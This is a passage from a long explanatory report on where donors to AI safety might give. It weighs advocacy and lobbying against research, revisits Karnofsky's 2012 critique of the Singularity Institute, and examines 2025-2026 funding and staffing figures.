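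If the commenter is right, a donor should first look for good advocacy that lacks money, then count the lost tax deduction as part of the cost of funding it. Giving up the deduction is worthwhile only if lobbying does much more good than the advocacy a 501(c)(3) can do. The author suspected that it does but expressed uncertainty, and the commenter wasn't sure.

### When advocacy backfires

Dickens believes that much past advocacy about AI increased the risk, because people who heard how important AI would be decided they should build it first. Some started companies and others called for a race with China. He recommends telling people that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, and emphasizing extinction over lesser harms such as unemployment. He calls this his best answer to the problem, and he lists systematic testing of such messages among the projects that need more work.

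MIRI has partly taken the opposite approach. AI StopWatch also covers jobs, robots and privacy, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will be more willing to hear about the long-term danger. A trial that showed each message to a similar group of people could show which makes them more cautious and which makes them want to win a race.

Dickens's best evidence on whether advocacy backfires comes from studies of protest. Some are natural experiments, in which chance events affect which places see a large protest. He reports that protests in these studies changed how people voted or how many turned out. He also cites Orazani and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, which found that peaceful protest increased support for a movement. There is some evidence that violence reduces support, and he found the evidence ambiguous for disruptive protests, such as blockading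 a company's offices.

These studies suggest that a peaceful march is unlikely to turn the public against its cause. They don't show that a march gets a law passed, because they measured opinions and votes. They also studied other movements, and AI may be different. Dickens reasoned that if protests don't backfire, tamer kinds of advocacy probably don't either, though he said he had no direct evidence for this. That inference is doubtful for private meetings, because an organization that gives a clumsy briefing can lose access to a legislator without any change in public opinion. He also admitted that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why they think so.

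A commenter on the MIRI update worried about a slower backfire. If MIRI tells everyone that alignment is extremely hard, and companies then make progress that looks real, MIRI could lose the credibility it needs for its other warnings. Someone replied that MIRI should state what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That approach is fair to the public, but it doesn't protect a donor whose other projects depend on the same reputation.

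The source of the money can also do harm. According to the 2026 forum post, support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, almost certainly hurt Carrick Flynn's chances of being elected. Dickens warned that a protest with one large funder may look like a fake grassroots movement, which is a reason for individuals to pay for protests instead.

Polarization could do more lasting damage, because a cause that belongs to one party stalls whenever the other party is in power. So far, the public hasn't split along party lines. In 2026, Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new regulator had set rules. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 72 percent of Democrats and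 63 percent of Republicans supported it. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute also put Sanders on the same program as Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

But voters can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. People who don't feel strongly about an issue may follow their party once its leaders take sides.

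### Laws that slow the wrong developers

Lobbyists could also win a law that makes things worse. Suppose a careful laboratory is 12 months ahead of a reckless one in another country, and a national law delays the careful one by 18 months. The reckless laboratory would then finish 6 months earlier than the careful one. If a treaty delayed both by 18 months, the careful laboratory would keep its lead and both would have more time to work on safety.

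Dickens mentions this objection briefly. He believes governments can avoid the problem, and takes it as a reason to prefer global agreements to national laws. How much it should worry a donor depends on what a careful laboratory could do with its lead. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine safe, as MIRI believes, it matters little who builds one first, and the national law in the example still delays the first machine by 12 months. The objection is much stronger for a donor who thinks the leading laboratory would probably make its machine safe.

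An agreement between the United States and China would need a way to check that both are complying. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that outsiders could check their work. According to Common Dreams, Casar sees national rules as a step toward such a deal, because adopting some first would show that the United States is serious. If he is right, a law that reduces careful developers' lead might still be worth having, provided the deal follows soon enough.

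A law can also be badly designed. Dickens isn't very worried about this, because legislatures can strengthen a weak law later. In a brief review of historical cases, he found that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not, though he also found examples of the opposite.

A federal bill from 2026 shows how one law can block later ones. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the leading AI developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. Some safety advocates thought this was a good trade because federal oversight is urgent. Others didn't want to stop states from strengthening their rules when Congress had achieved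 nothing. Equal gifts to lobbyists on both sides would have worked against each other. The value of a gift to advocacy therefore depends on which policies the advocates support, a question Dickens had largely set aside.

### Whether good laws are within reach

Dickens reports that *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book, found that most factors didn't predict whether a lobbying effort would succeed. One of the best predictors was the number of lobbyists who had previously worked as government policymakers, so he suggested that safety groups hire such people. That may be good advice, but the correlation may exist because former officials choose causes that are likely to win or work for clients with other advantages. Even if donors knew exactly what predicts success, they wouldn't know how much another $100,000 improves the odds.

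The 2026 forum post treated the industry's victories as evidence that lobbying works. In one example, the Senate approved a measure that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain foreign countries, and negotiators dropped it after the chip company Nvidia lobbied against it. This suggests that a very rich company can help stop a bill. A small charity trying to pass one has a harder job, because opponents can block the bill at any stage.

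A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that an AI bill could probably get those votes from 2027. But Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. 80,000 Hours doubts that a strong bill could get that many, and thinks a bill weak enough to get them might not be very useful. It sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, tightening export controls on chips, and perhaps protecting whistleblowers.

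These measures are much more modest than the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. The value of a donation to either depends on how much it raises the chance of success and how much success would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a whistleblower law has a 50 percent chance of passing and would cut that risk by 0.1 percentage points, while a treaty has a 1 percent chance and would cut it by 10 points. (These numbers are invented too.) The treaty would remove more risk on average, 0.1 points compared with 0.05 for the law. But if $1 million raises the law's chance by 5 percentage points and the treaty's by 0.01, the gift removes 0.005 points of risk if spent on the law and 0.001 if spent on the treaty. A donor can't get these two increases from any of the protest or lobbying studies that Dickens cites.

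## The case for funding something else

A donor who can't tell how much a gift would help a whistleblower law or a treaty may wonder whether to fund any of this work. According to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the charity evaluator's followers had asked several times what a donation to the Singularity Institute was worth. That year, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had created, argued that friendly AI research was not a cost-effective way to lower the risk of human extinction.

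### Research that nobody can divide into tasks

The LessWrong skeptic doubted that anyone knew how to begin. Steady progress on a large problem requires breaking it into tasks that a person can sit down and do, which the skeptic called "taskification". We know that people can do this for making a sandwich, because many have made one. Nobody has built a friendly AI, so there was no such evidence that people could break that problem down. The skeptic thought a solution required a list of tasks, though having the list wouldn't guarantee a solution.

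Past successes in science offer less reassurance than they seem to, because people remember the problems researchers solved and forget the rest. For example, mathematicians still don't know whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors, such as 6), a question inspired by the ancient Greeks.

The skeptic could imagine how programmers might build AGI, by approximating a known mathematical model of an ideal learner. But making it friendly would mean getting it to treat human beings as special, and the skeptic couldn't see how to start on that without knowing how the machine worked. If nobody can start, a donation to that work has little expected value, however much is at stake.

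One commenter suggested starting with decision theory. Researchers would work out what information defines a decision problem, then learn to extract that information from a real agent, such as a person. Finally, they would write an efficient program to continue solving that person's problem. The skeptic agreed that the first step might be feasible, but said the later ones needed to be broken down in the same detail.

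Another commenter pointed out that nobody had a clear approach to building an atomic bomb in 1939, yet atomic bombs destroyed cities in 1945. That date is a little late, since physicists had split uranium by the start of 1939, but the skeptic looked up the history and found a better example. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of useful atomic power as "moonshine". The skeptic decided to trust experts' pessimism somewhat less, but still thought that research without a compelling agenda had almost no chance of success.

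The skeptic also thought that if somebody divided the problem into tractable tasks, academics might take an interest and solve it without donors. That leaves finding the tasks as the only useful work for a donor to fund. The skeptic agreed that such work could be valuable, and MIRI's 2013 workshops were partly an attempt to do it.

The objection is much weaker than it was against technical work in general. The researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 could list many specific projects, partly because they had working AI systems to study. The length of their list doesn't show whether all those projects together would make a superintelligent machine safe.

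### Copying a trustworthy brain

The skeptic preferred whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. If the brain belonged to an intelligent and trustworthy person who cared about others, nobody would have to write human values in code, because the copy would already have them.

A commenter replied that emulation and the technologies leading to it already received 1,000 to 10,000 times as much money as friendly AI, which the commenter guessed received $1 million to $2 million a year. The commenter pointed to a $100 million supercomputer that researchers used partly to simulate neurons. That machine cost only 50 to 100 times as much as a year of friendly AI research, and it was one purchase with several uses. Even the lower multiple would require counting at least $1 billion a year of other research on the brain.

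The guess about friendly AI was reasonable and may even have been high. The Singularity Institute told GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year in total, including managers' salaries and a fellowship program. But the commenter compared a narrow count of AI research with a wide count of emulation research. Most people who study brain anatomy aren't trying to make a safe copy of a trustworthy person. If we count only people working on safe emulation, that work may have been just as neglected as friendly AI.

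Emulation might also make things worse. Before anyone could copy a human brain, they would probably copy a simpler one, such as a fruit fly's. One commenter expected somebody to enlarge that copy 10,000 times and modify it until it did something profitable. Participants in a 2011 workshop concluded that faster progress on emulation would probably increase the risk from AI. But Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, argued in 2012 that emulation was safer than trying to design a safe AGI.

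### Where to stop counting indirect benefits

The skeptic also told the commenter who recommended decision theory that, while it might eventually lead to a friendly AI, so might solid-state physics. A discovery in physics could lead to cheap new products that meet people's needs and reduce political unrest. Armies in stable countries might then develop AI more carefully, which might give somebody enough time to find a better approach to safety.

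The skeptic meant the example to show that decision theory deserved no special priority, but it also shows a problem with widening the definition of friendly AI research. If indirect benefits count, teaching children to read and treating malaria can count too, and the term no longer helps a donor decide what to fund.

A donor who ruled out work that helps only through a long chain of cause and effect would exclude the physics, but also much of the work that the widest definition includes. The physics story has six uncertain steps, from the discovery to the better approach, and if each has a 50 percent chance, the whole chain has about a 1.6 percent chance. Lobbying also works through a long chain, from drafting a bill to enforcing it.

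A better rule is to ask whether the donor would choose a different project if AI posed no risk. A physicist would study the same materials anyway, so the physics doesn't count as friendly AI research. Few people would study how a program can approve its own successor unless they were worried about self-improving AI, so that research does count. A forecast of when AI will match human researchers counts if a donor commissions it to choose between safety projects. This rule is stricter than the Future of Life Institute's, which asks for a coherent plan, because a determined physicist could write such a plan.

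The rule has a drawback, since it excludes safety methods that companies would develop anyway for commercial reasons. For a donor, this is mostly an advantage, because a gift toward such a method changes little. Muehlhauser's example of iodine deficiency, in which better nutrition produces wiser leaders two generations later, is a harder case. People who have never thought about AI already have good reasons to fund iodine, so the rule puts it outside the field even if Muehlhauser's story is true.

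A project outside the field can still do more good than the best project inside it, once all the benefits of each are counted, including any effect on AI. In a 2013 discussion of MIRI, one participant argued that it would be a miracle if the Against Malaria Foundation, which donors choose because it saves lives cheaply today, also did the most to affect the arrival of superintelligent machines. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who recommends bed nets for their effect on AI, but it doesn't show that MIRI did more good overall.

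Advances in solid-state physics also produce faster computer chips, which would probably bring AGI sooner. When a donation affects the risk only indirectly, the donor often can't tell whether it raises or lowers the risk, let alone by how much.

### Karnofsky's advice to keep the money

Karnofsky explained in 2012 why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising area for philanthropy, so his objections were to this charity and its approach.

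Karnofsky had begun to set out his doubts a year earlier in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and supporter of the institute. He compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. In their jointly edited exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at more than 10 percent, and felt like someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if it is too early to find one. Karnofsky said that people who know nothing about bombs may not be able to help the bomb squad, and should put their energy into other important problems. Amodei, who also took part, added that the actions they associated with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off.

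In 2012, Karnofsky estimated that if the institute built a very powerful AI with goals it believed were friendly, the chance of catastrophe would be above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or close to meaningless. If we treat the two judgments as independent, the chance that the theory would both matter and work is below 1 percent.

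He thought developers could reduce the danger by building "tools" instead of "agents". Google Maps is a tool because it calculates and displays a route, while an agent would also drive the car. A very intelligent tool could help people study how to make agents safe, which might make earlier theories unnecessary. In his view, the institute was encouraging people to build agents, so its work would increase the risk if it had any effect.

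Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied that tools have hidden dangers too, and that the world needed experts who could judge both tool and agent designs. Muehlhauser added that because agents are more powerful, the seventh team might build one even if the first six built only tools. Companies now sell AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, as he expected. But this also supports Karnofsky's point that a programmer who ignores ordinary caution to get ahead is unlikely to stop and apply a theory of friendliness. Karnofsky thought security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents would do more good than such a theory. Campaigning for those measures counts as friendly AI research on the widest definition.

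Much of the critique was about the organization. Karnofsky found its arguments vague, its endorsements unimpressive, and its daily activities only loosely connected to its goals. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 percent of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who had recently taken over, conceded many of the complaints. He said the institute had spent its time building a movement because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and people who cared enough to join.

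Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes made even a tiny chance of success worth funding. He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an enormous reward if you hand over your wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, you have to hand it over if you simply multiply the reward by its probability. Karnofsky (2016) recalled thinking for some time that this was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters. But Yudkowsky also rejected the argument from tiny chances, and Muehlhauser said the probability of a large impact was not tiny.

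Both men were talking about the cause as much as the charity, but in 2013 Shulman separated the two. He thought that all work on AI risk over time, combined, had a worthwhile chance of making an enormous difference, but that MIRI's share had to be far smaller. MIRI was small, its approach might turn out to be irrelevant, AGI might be too far away, and other people might do the same work later. A donor who values a gift by multiplying the value of the whole cause by its chance of success will therefore greatly overestimate what the gift achieves.

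In his answer to these replies, Karnofsky agreed that several of his criticisms were weaker if the institute had a broad mission to reduce AI risk by whatever means worked, but he said such a mission also made it harder to evaluate. A donor can ask a group with one narrow research goal what it has produced and who else is pursuing that goal. If a group might do anything, the donor has to trust the judgment of its staff, so Karnofsky wanted stronger evidence that they were exceptional. MIRI asked donors for the same kind of trust in its later fundraiser.

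Karnofsky advised people who cared about extinction to put their money into a donor-advised fund, which gives donors an immediate tax deduction and lets them invest the money and recommend grants later. He argued that this would give the institute an incentive to improve and keep the money available in case a better charity appeared. Muehlhauser objected that the institute was already improving and needed money to continue. He also thought it was easier to reform a charity with donors, staff and experience than to start another. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked what kind of organization would meet Karnofsky's standard, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money.

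More options for donors did appear, such as the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014. MIRI later judged that much of its research had failed, which fits Karnofsky's prediction, though no one could have known what the people it recruited would go on to do.

Karnofsky once supposed that AI experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned about the risk, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he abandoned this view as he got to know the experts better and saw how they received Bostrom's book. His critique is therefore weak evidence against AI safety as a cause today, but his questions about feedback and competence still apply to any charity in the field.

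### Rivals that donors considered in 2013

Muehlhauser's own list of competitors in 2013 included forecasting and spreading effective altruism. Shulman spent a month with effective altruists in England that year and reported that donors were also considering charity evaluation, career advice and saving. The table sorts these and a few related uses of money by whether a donor would choose them because of AI, and then by which definition would include them.

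| Use of money | Narrow definition | Broad research definition | Widest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing charities that work on AI risk | Rival | Part of the field | Part of the field |
| Comparing charities in general | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Forecasting AI progress | Rival | Part of the field | Part of the field |
| Making an emulated brain safe | Part of the field | Part of the field | Part of the field |
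| Mapping brains in general | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Enhancing human intelligence | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Persuading AI developers to adopt better values | Rival | Rival | Part of the field |
| Saving in a donor-advised fund | Depends on the later grant | Depends on the later grant | Depends on the later grant |

Some donors gave to GiveWell's recommended charities to help GiveWell grow, expecting it to turn to larger risks later. Shulman thought this reason became weaker every year, because another dollar made half as much difference to GiveWell each time its total doubled. Muehlhauser had the impression that factors other than money made it hard for GiveWell to hire researchers. A donor who wanted better evaluation could do more by funding a researcher who had no salary yet.

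The expectation about GiveWell turned out to be right. The project it started to look beyond foreign aid became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. That success doesn't show that buying bed nets in 2013 contributed to it.

Forecasting had a clearer need for money. Muehlhauser said he knew effective altruists who could collect data on past AI progress and spending, but he couldn't pay them. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had moved from technical problems to strategy, worried more about a shortage of suitable people. Both thought learning faster was worth more than having more money to spend later. Muehlhauser expected large funders to follow good evidence, so a small gift that produced the evidence sooner could influence how a much larger sum was spent.

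Human enhancement appeals to donors who fear that the safety problem is too hard for people as they are. But cleverer people might also build dangerous machines sooner. In Gooen and Shovelain's model of a race between friendly AI research and general AI research, speeding up both by 10 percent doesn't change which finishes first, but the race ends sooner. Enhancement helps in that model only if it speeds up friendly AI research more than general AI research, perhaps because careful people are the first to use it.

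### Giving later

Shulman defended saving by imagining a donor in 1960 who could either have ten smart people work on friendly AI for the next 20 years, or have a billion dollars, a large movement and better forecasting methods starting in 1990. The second option looks much better, because nobody in 1960 was close to building an AGI.

The example assumes that waiting produces a lot of money. If hiring the ten researchers cost $20 million (an invented figure), that sum would have to grow by about 14 percent a year for 30 years to reach a billion. Investments rarely do that well for so long, so most of the billion would have to come from new donors. The example therefore supports building a movement more than it supports investing money to donate later.

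Under the logarithmic rule, delaying a donation reduces the good it does if the field's spending grows faster than the donor's savings. Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year and spending on AI safety grows by 20 percent a year (both rates are invented). After five years, each dollar has become $1.28, but the field's budget is 2.49 times as large, so the saved gift does about half as much good as it would have done at the start. Waiting is worthwhile only if the donor learns enough to find a project about twice as good.

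The delay is harder to justify if transformative AI might arrive first and make the money useless. If the chance of its arriving in the next five years is 25 percent, the low end of Dickens's range, the later project has to be about 2.6 times as good as the one available now. If the chance is 75 percent, the high end, the later project has to be nearly 8 times as good. Saving for a year or two to investigate a field can still make sense, especially for a new donor, but a plan to give in 2040 is hard to reconcile with Dickens's forecast.

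### Changing people's values instead

An AI that reliably does what its makers want can still do harm if they want something harmful. In his correspondence with Tallinn, Karnofsky worried more about someone using a very powerful tool to take over the world than about someone connecting it to a program with a senseless goal. A technical method for controlling AI wouldn't prevent such a takeover and might make it easier. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others have therefore argued for improving the morals of the people who will build advanced AI. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed research on moral enhancement, which would use technology as well as education to make people behave better.

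A change in values might also last longer than other reforms. Christiano doubted that most social changes would still matter after a large part of civilization's lifetime, but he made an exception for changes in values.

Anyone who makes this argument has to concede that the technical problem may be easier. A small group can solve a technical problem and give everyone the solution, while moral reform has to reach every group that could do great harm. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a dangerous AI, and each has a 90 percent chance of using it well. The chance that all ten use it well is about 35 percent. Raising each laboratory's chance to 95 percent would be a major achievement and would bring the combined chance to about 60 percent, but nobody has shown how to improve the character of ten competing organizations by a deadline.

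The two approaches also address different failures. Better control doesn't help if the laboratory wants to dominate everyone else. Changing the laboratory's values could prevent that misuse, but it wouldn't help if the laboratory couldn't control its machine. A donor should favor value change only if misuse is the larger danger and the project can influence a specific group of people.

### Which alternatives still compete

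Donors in 2025 and 2026 still compare AI safety with GiveWell's charities, as did the student who worked out what a safety career was worth. That comparison matters most to people who think the risk is small or give little weight to future generations. Funding evaluation also remains an option, and Rethink Priorities is one of the groups that do it.

Much of the rest now counts as part of the field, as forecasting does in the Singapore agenda. Edelman and colleagues propose aligning companies and governments along with their AI systems, which is a newer version of the old argument about values. Dickens's study also covered the effect of advanced AI on animals, which raises the question of whose interests a safe AI should serve.

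Emulation, enhancement and long-term saving all need time. If transformative AI arrives within five years, a brain-mapping program will probably be unfinished, and a child who benefits from a nutrition program now will still be at school. These projects make more sense to a donor who expects AI to take decades, or who thinks governments might agree to the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. A long halt would give the projects time to finish, so successful advocacy for one would make them more valuable.

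## Who already pays for each kind of work

Much of the argument for funding advocacy is that research already has most of the money. This claim is hard to check, because funders sort their grants by program, governments and companies pay into the same funds, and many organizations do several kinds of work. Most available figures are estimates pieced together from grant databases, staff pages and job advertisements.

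### What philanthropists give

The fullest list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where people post projects for donors to fund. It covers 13 funders. Its figures, many of which are best guesses, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals count some money twice because some funders give through others.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
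|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its allocation for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
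| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its first round, with no results published yet |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |

The 2026 column overstates the money for AI safety because several rows cover other subjects or are based on plans. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. That figure left out $160 million for the research group Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Adding both amounts brings the total to about $517 million, roughly half of the $1 billion in the table.

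The 2025 figure has problems too. Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324 million for that year, and Manifund adds $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. But Coefficient also reported committing $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who want to join the field). That is more than the AI fund's listed total, even though the fund also pays for governance research. A donor who relies on the database will probably miss some funding and can't tell which kind of work received it.

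The 13 funders are also less independent of each other than they appear. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and Jaan Tallinn is providing the other $34 million. Both men support Lightcone Commons. A project that neither of them likes therefore has far fewer potential funders.

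*We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, predicts that billions of dollars will flow into AI safety, some of it from employees of AI companies, and warns that there aren't enough grantmakers to spend it well. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders have about 140 staff working on AI safety, only three of them at the OpenAI Foundation. Small projects can therefore go unfunded even as total funding grows. In grantmaking.ai's own first round, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but its $1 million paid for only 33 projects.

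A funder's source of money may also affect what work it supports. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's resilience program lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but not campaigning for laws. The foundation had not published the program's grants by 1 November, so outsiders can't check what the program has funded. Other funders try to avoid conflicts of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

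### Governments and companies

Government spending is harder to separate from private spending. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charitable funders also contribute, and nobody has published how much each gave. In the United States, two federal science agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of technical research. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, which is useful for technical research but not for lobbying.

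Staff numbers give a clearer division. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work. The author looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess. Regrouping the post's rows by employer gives this table:

| Kind of work | Leading AI companies | Government bodies | Charities, universities and others | Total |
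|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 90 | 51 | 463 | 604 |
| Strategy, forecasting and governance | 20 | 85 | 299 | 404 |
| Advocacy | 0 | 0 | 79 | 79 |

(Another six people support whistleblowers or monitor companies.)

The company figures are probably the least reliable. The post gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff and Anthropic 40, but one reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. The author counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that including staff who sometimes work on safety could add a lot. Another reader noticed that the author kept revising the figures for past years upward, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The shortfall is probably smaller, because the new version also uses each organization's present size for every year since its founding, which inflates the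 early years.

The categories are uncertain as well. The 404 people in the second row include 50 at the European AI Office, which is a regulator. Epoch AI, a forecasting group, is on both the technical and non-technical lists. The post also lists 20 people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center in Washington. But a commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), the previous version of the count, said CSET had well under ten researchers focused on safety. CSET may have hired more since then, or the new count may include people who study other questions about AI.

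### How labels change the totals

The 2026 forum post that urged donors to fund lobbying describes a search for the word "policy" among 158 grants that Coefficient's AI fund made in 2025, which found three. A commenter replied with at least five more policy grants, each above $1 million. The funder's own list, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes three of these, none with "policy" in its title: $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and $2.3 million for advocacy by a group called Global Shield.

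The author replied that the search was mainly for 501(c)(4) groups, and that the commenter's examples all seemed to be 501(c)(3) charities. The evidence still suggests that Coefficient gives little to groups that can lobby without limit, but it doesn't show that Coefficient neglects policy. The grant count has also changed, because Coefficient adds older grants to its database late. Manifund later found 189 grants in the same fund for the same year.

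An organization's label can also omit part of its work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says that FAR.AI, a technical research charity, will use the money to expand its research team and start a technical governance division. Counting the whole sum as technical work would therefore overstate technical spending. A search for "AI safety" programs will also miss some mainstream foundations. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for meetings of scientists on AI risk, which the foundation filed under "Special Initiatives" in 2025 and under democracy and rights in 2026.

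Manifund tried to solve these problems with a database called Trace. It listed $2.8 billion in AI safety grants when *Announcing Trace* came out in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Trace includes rough estimates on the principle that a guess is better than nothing. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, only 9 percent of the fund's total in Trace comes from individual grants.

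To count safety papers instead of dollars, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own definition of safety research. It defines it as research that helps AI systems perform their intended functions in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Analysts at CSET labeled articles using this definition, and ETO built a classifier to reproduce their judgments across the English-language AI literature.

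ETO's definition includes studies of bias but tends to exclude public policy research, because such work shapes developers' incentives instead of showing directly how to make a system safe. It also excludes research agendas, so the Singapore document on safety priorities would not count as safety research. ETO describes the definition as broad and asks readers to treat its figures as estimates. A donor worried about catastrophe could overestimate the size of the field from these figures, because many of the papers concern something else.

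The biggest disagreement about labels is over universities. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer argued that AI safety was less neglected than people thought, because academics in nearby fields were also solving parts of the problem. The writer estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, then calculated the share of their work that was relevant:

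relevant share = L × (C × V + S)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and V is the part of that research that also helps make current systems safer. S is the share of AI research that aims directly at making current systems safer. L is the part of all this safety work that would still help with much more advanced AI.

Suppose that C is 90 percent, V is 5 percent, S is 2 percent and L is 10 percent (all invented figures). The relevant share is then 0.65 percent, or 585 of 90,000 academics. The writer assumed that work in a nearby field was 80 percent less useful than work aimed at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 117 specialists, about as many as the 110 researchers in a 2019 review of explicit safety work. But the result is proportional to L, which nobody has measured. If L is 1 percent, academia contributes the equivalent of only 12 specialists.

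The main critic thought the core problems needed focused attention, and guessed that the explicit AI safety field had done about 70 percent of the valuable work. Another participant pointed out that every cause gets help from related fields. Universities employ many people who study animals, for example, but that doesn't mean animal welfare has plenty of money. If all causes benefit equally, counting this help doesn't change their ranking. The writer agreed that the estimate probably didn't change the priority of AI safety as a whole.

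Existing funding could change which safety project a donor picks. A participant who installed AI systems in radiology clinics said companies had strong commercial reasons to fix models that fail on unfamiliar images. The same person thought at least 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions did little to reveal how the models work inside. On this view, the two topics differ greatly in how much they need donations, even though they have thousands of papers between them. A donor would learn more from asking who is working on a particular problem, and why, than from looking at the size of computer science as a field.

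### Is advocacy short of money?

A Future of Life Institute interview from about 2017 reported that Seb Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism had already found that strategy, outreach and policy had not kept up with the growth of safety research. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that major funders have since moved toward policy, especially after the release of ChatGPT. Three more recent claims quantify the remaining gap.

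The first comes from the summary of the report by Dickens, which puts spending on implementation below 10 percent of spending on research without explaining the estimate. As a rough check, the 79 advocates in the staffing table equal about 8 percent of the 1,008 people in the other two rows, or about 10 percent if governments and AI companies are excluded. The claim is plausible for staff numbers, and the share of money may be lower still, because technical researchers often need expensive computing. But the summary's "implementation" includes drafting laws and turning technical ideas into standards, and some of the people who do this work may appear in the governance row.

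The second is the estimate of three governance researchers for every advocate, which Dickens took from Jason Green-Lowe. It falls within the range given by the staffing post's data on non-technical organizations. Counting only those labeled "research" or "forecasting" gives 2.3 researchers per advocate, and adding those labeled "governance" gives 5.1. Neither source shows how many researchers also brief officials, which is part of what advocates do.

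According to the 2026 forum post, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) AI safety group, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, spent $310,000. That ratio of more than 300 to 1 compares a whole industry with one organization.

The industry's figure is broad. To support it, the post cites the nearly $92 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025. Those issues can include government contracts and chip exports as well as safety rules. The post also cites the $36 million that eight large technology companies spent on lobbying in the first half of the year, though those companies lobby on much besides AI.

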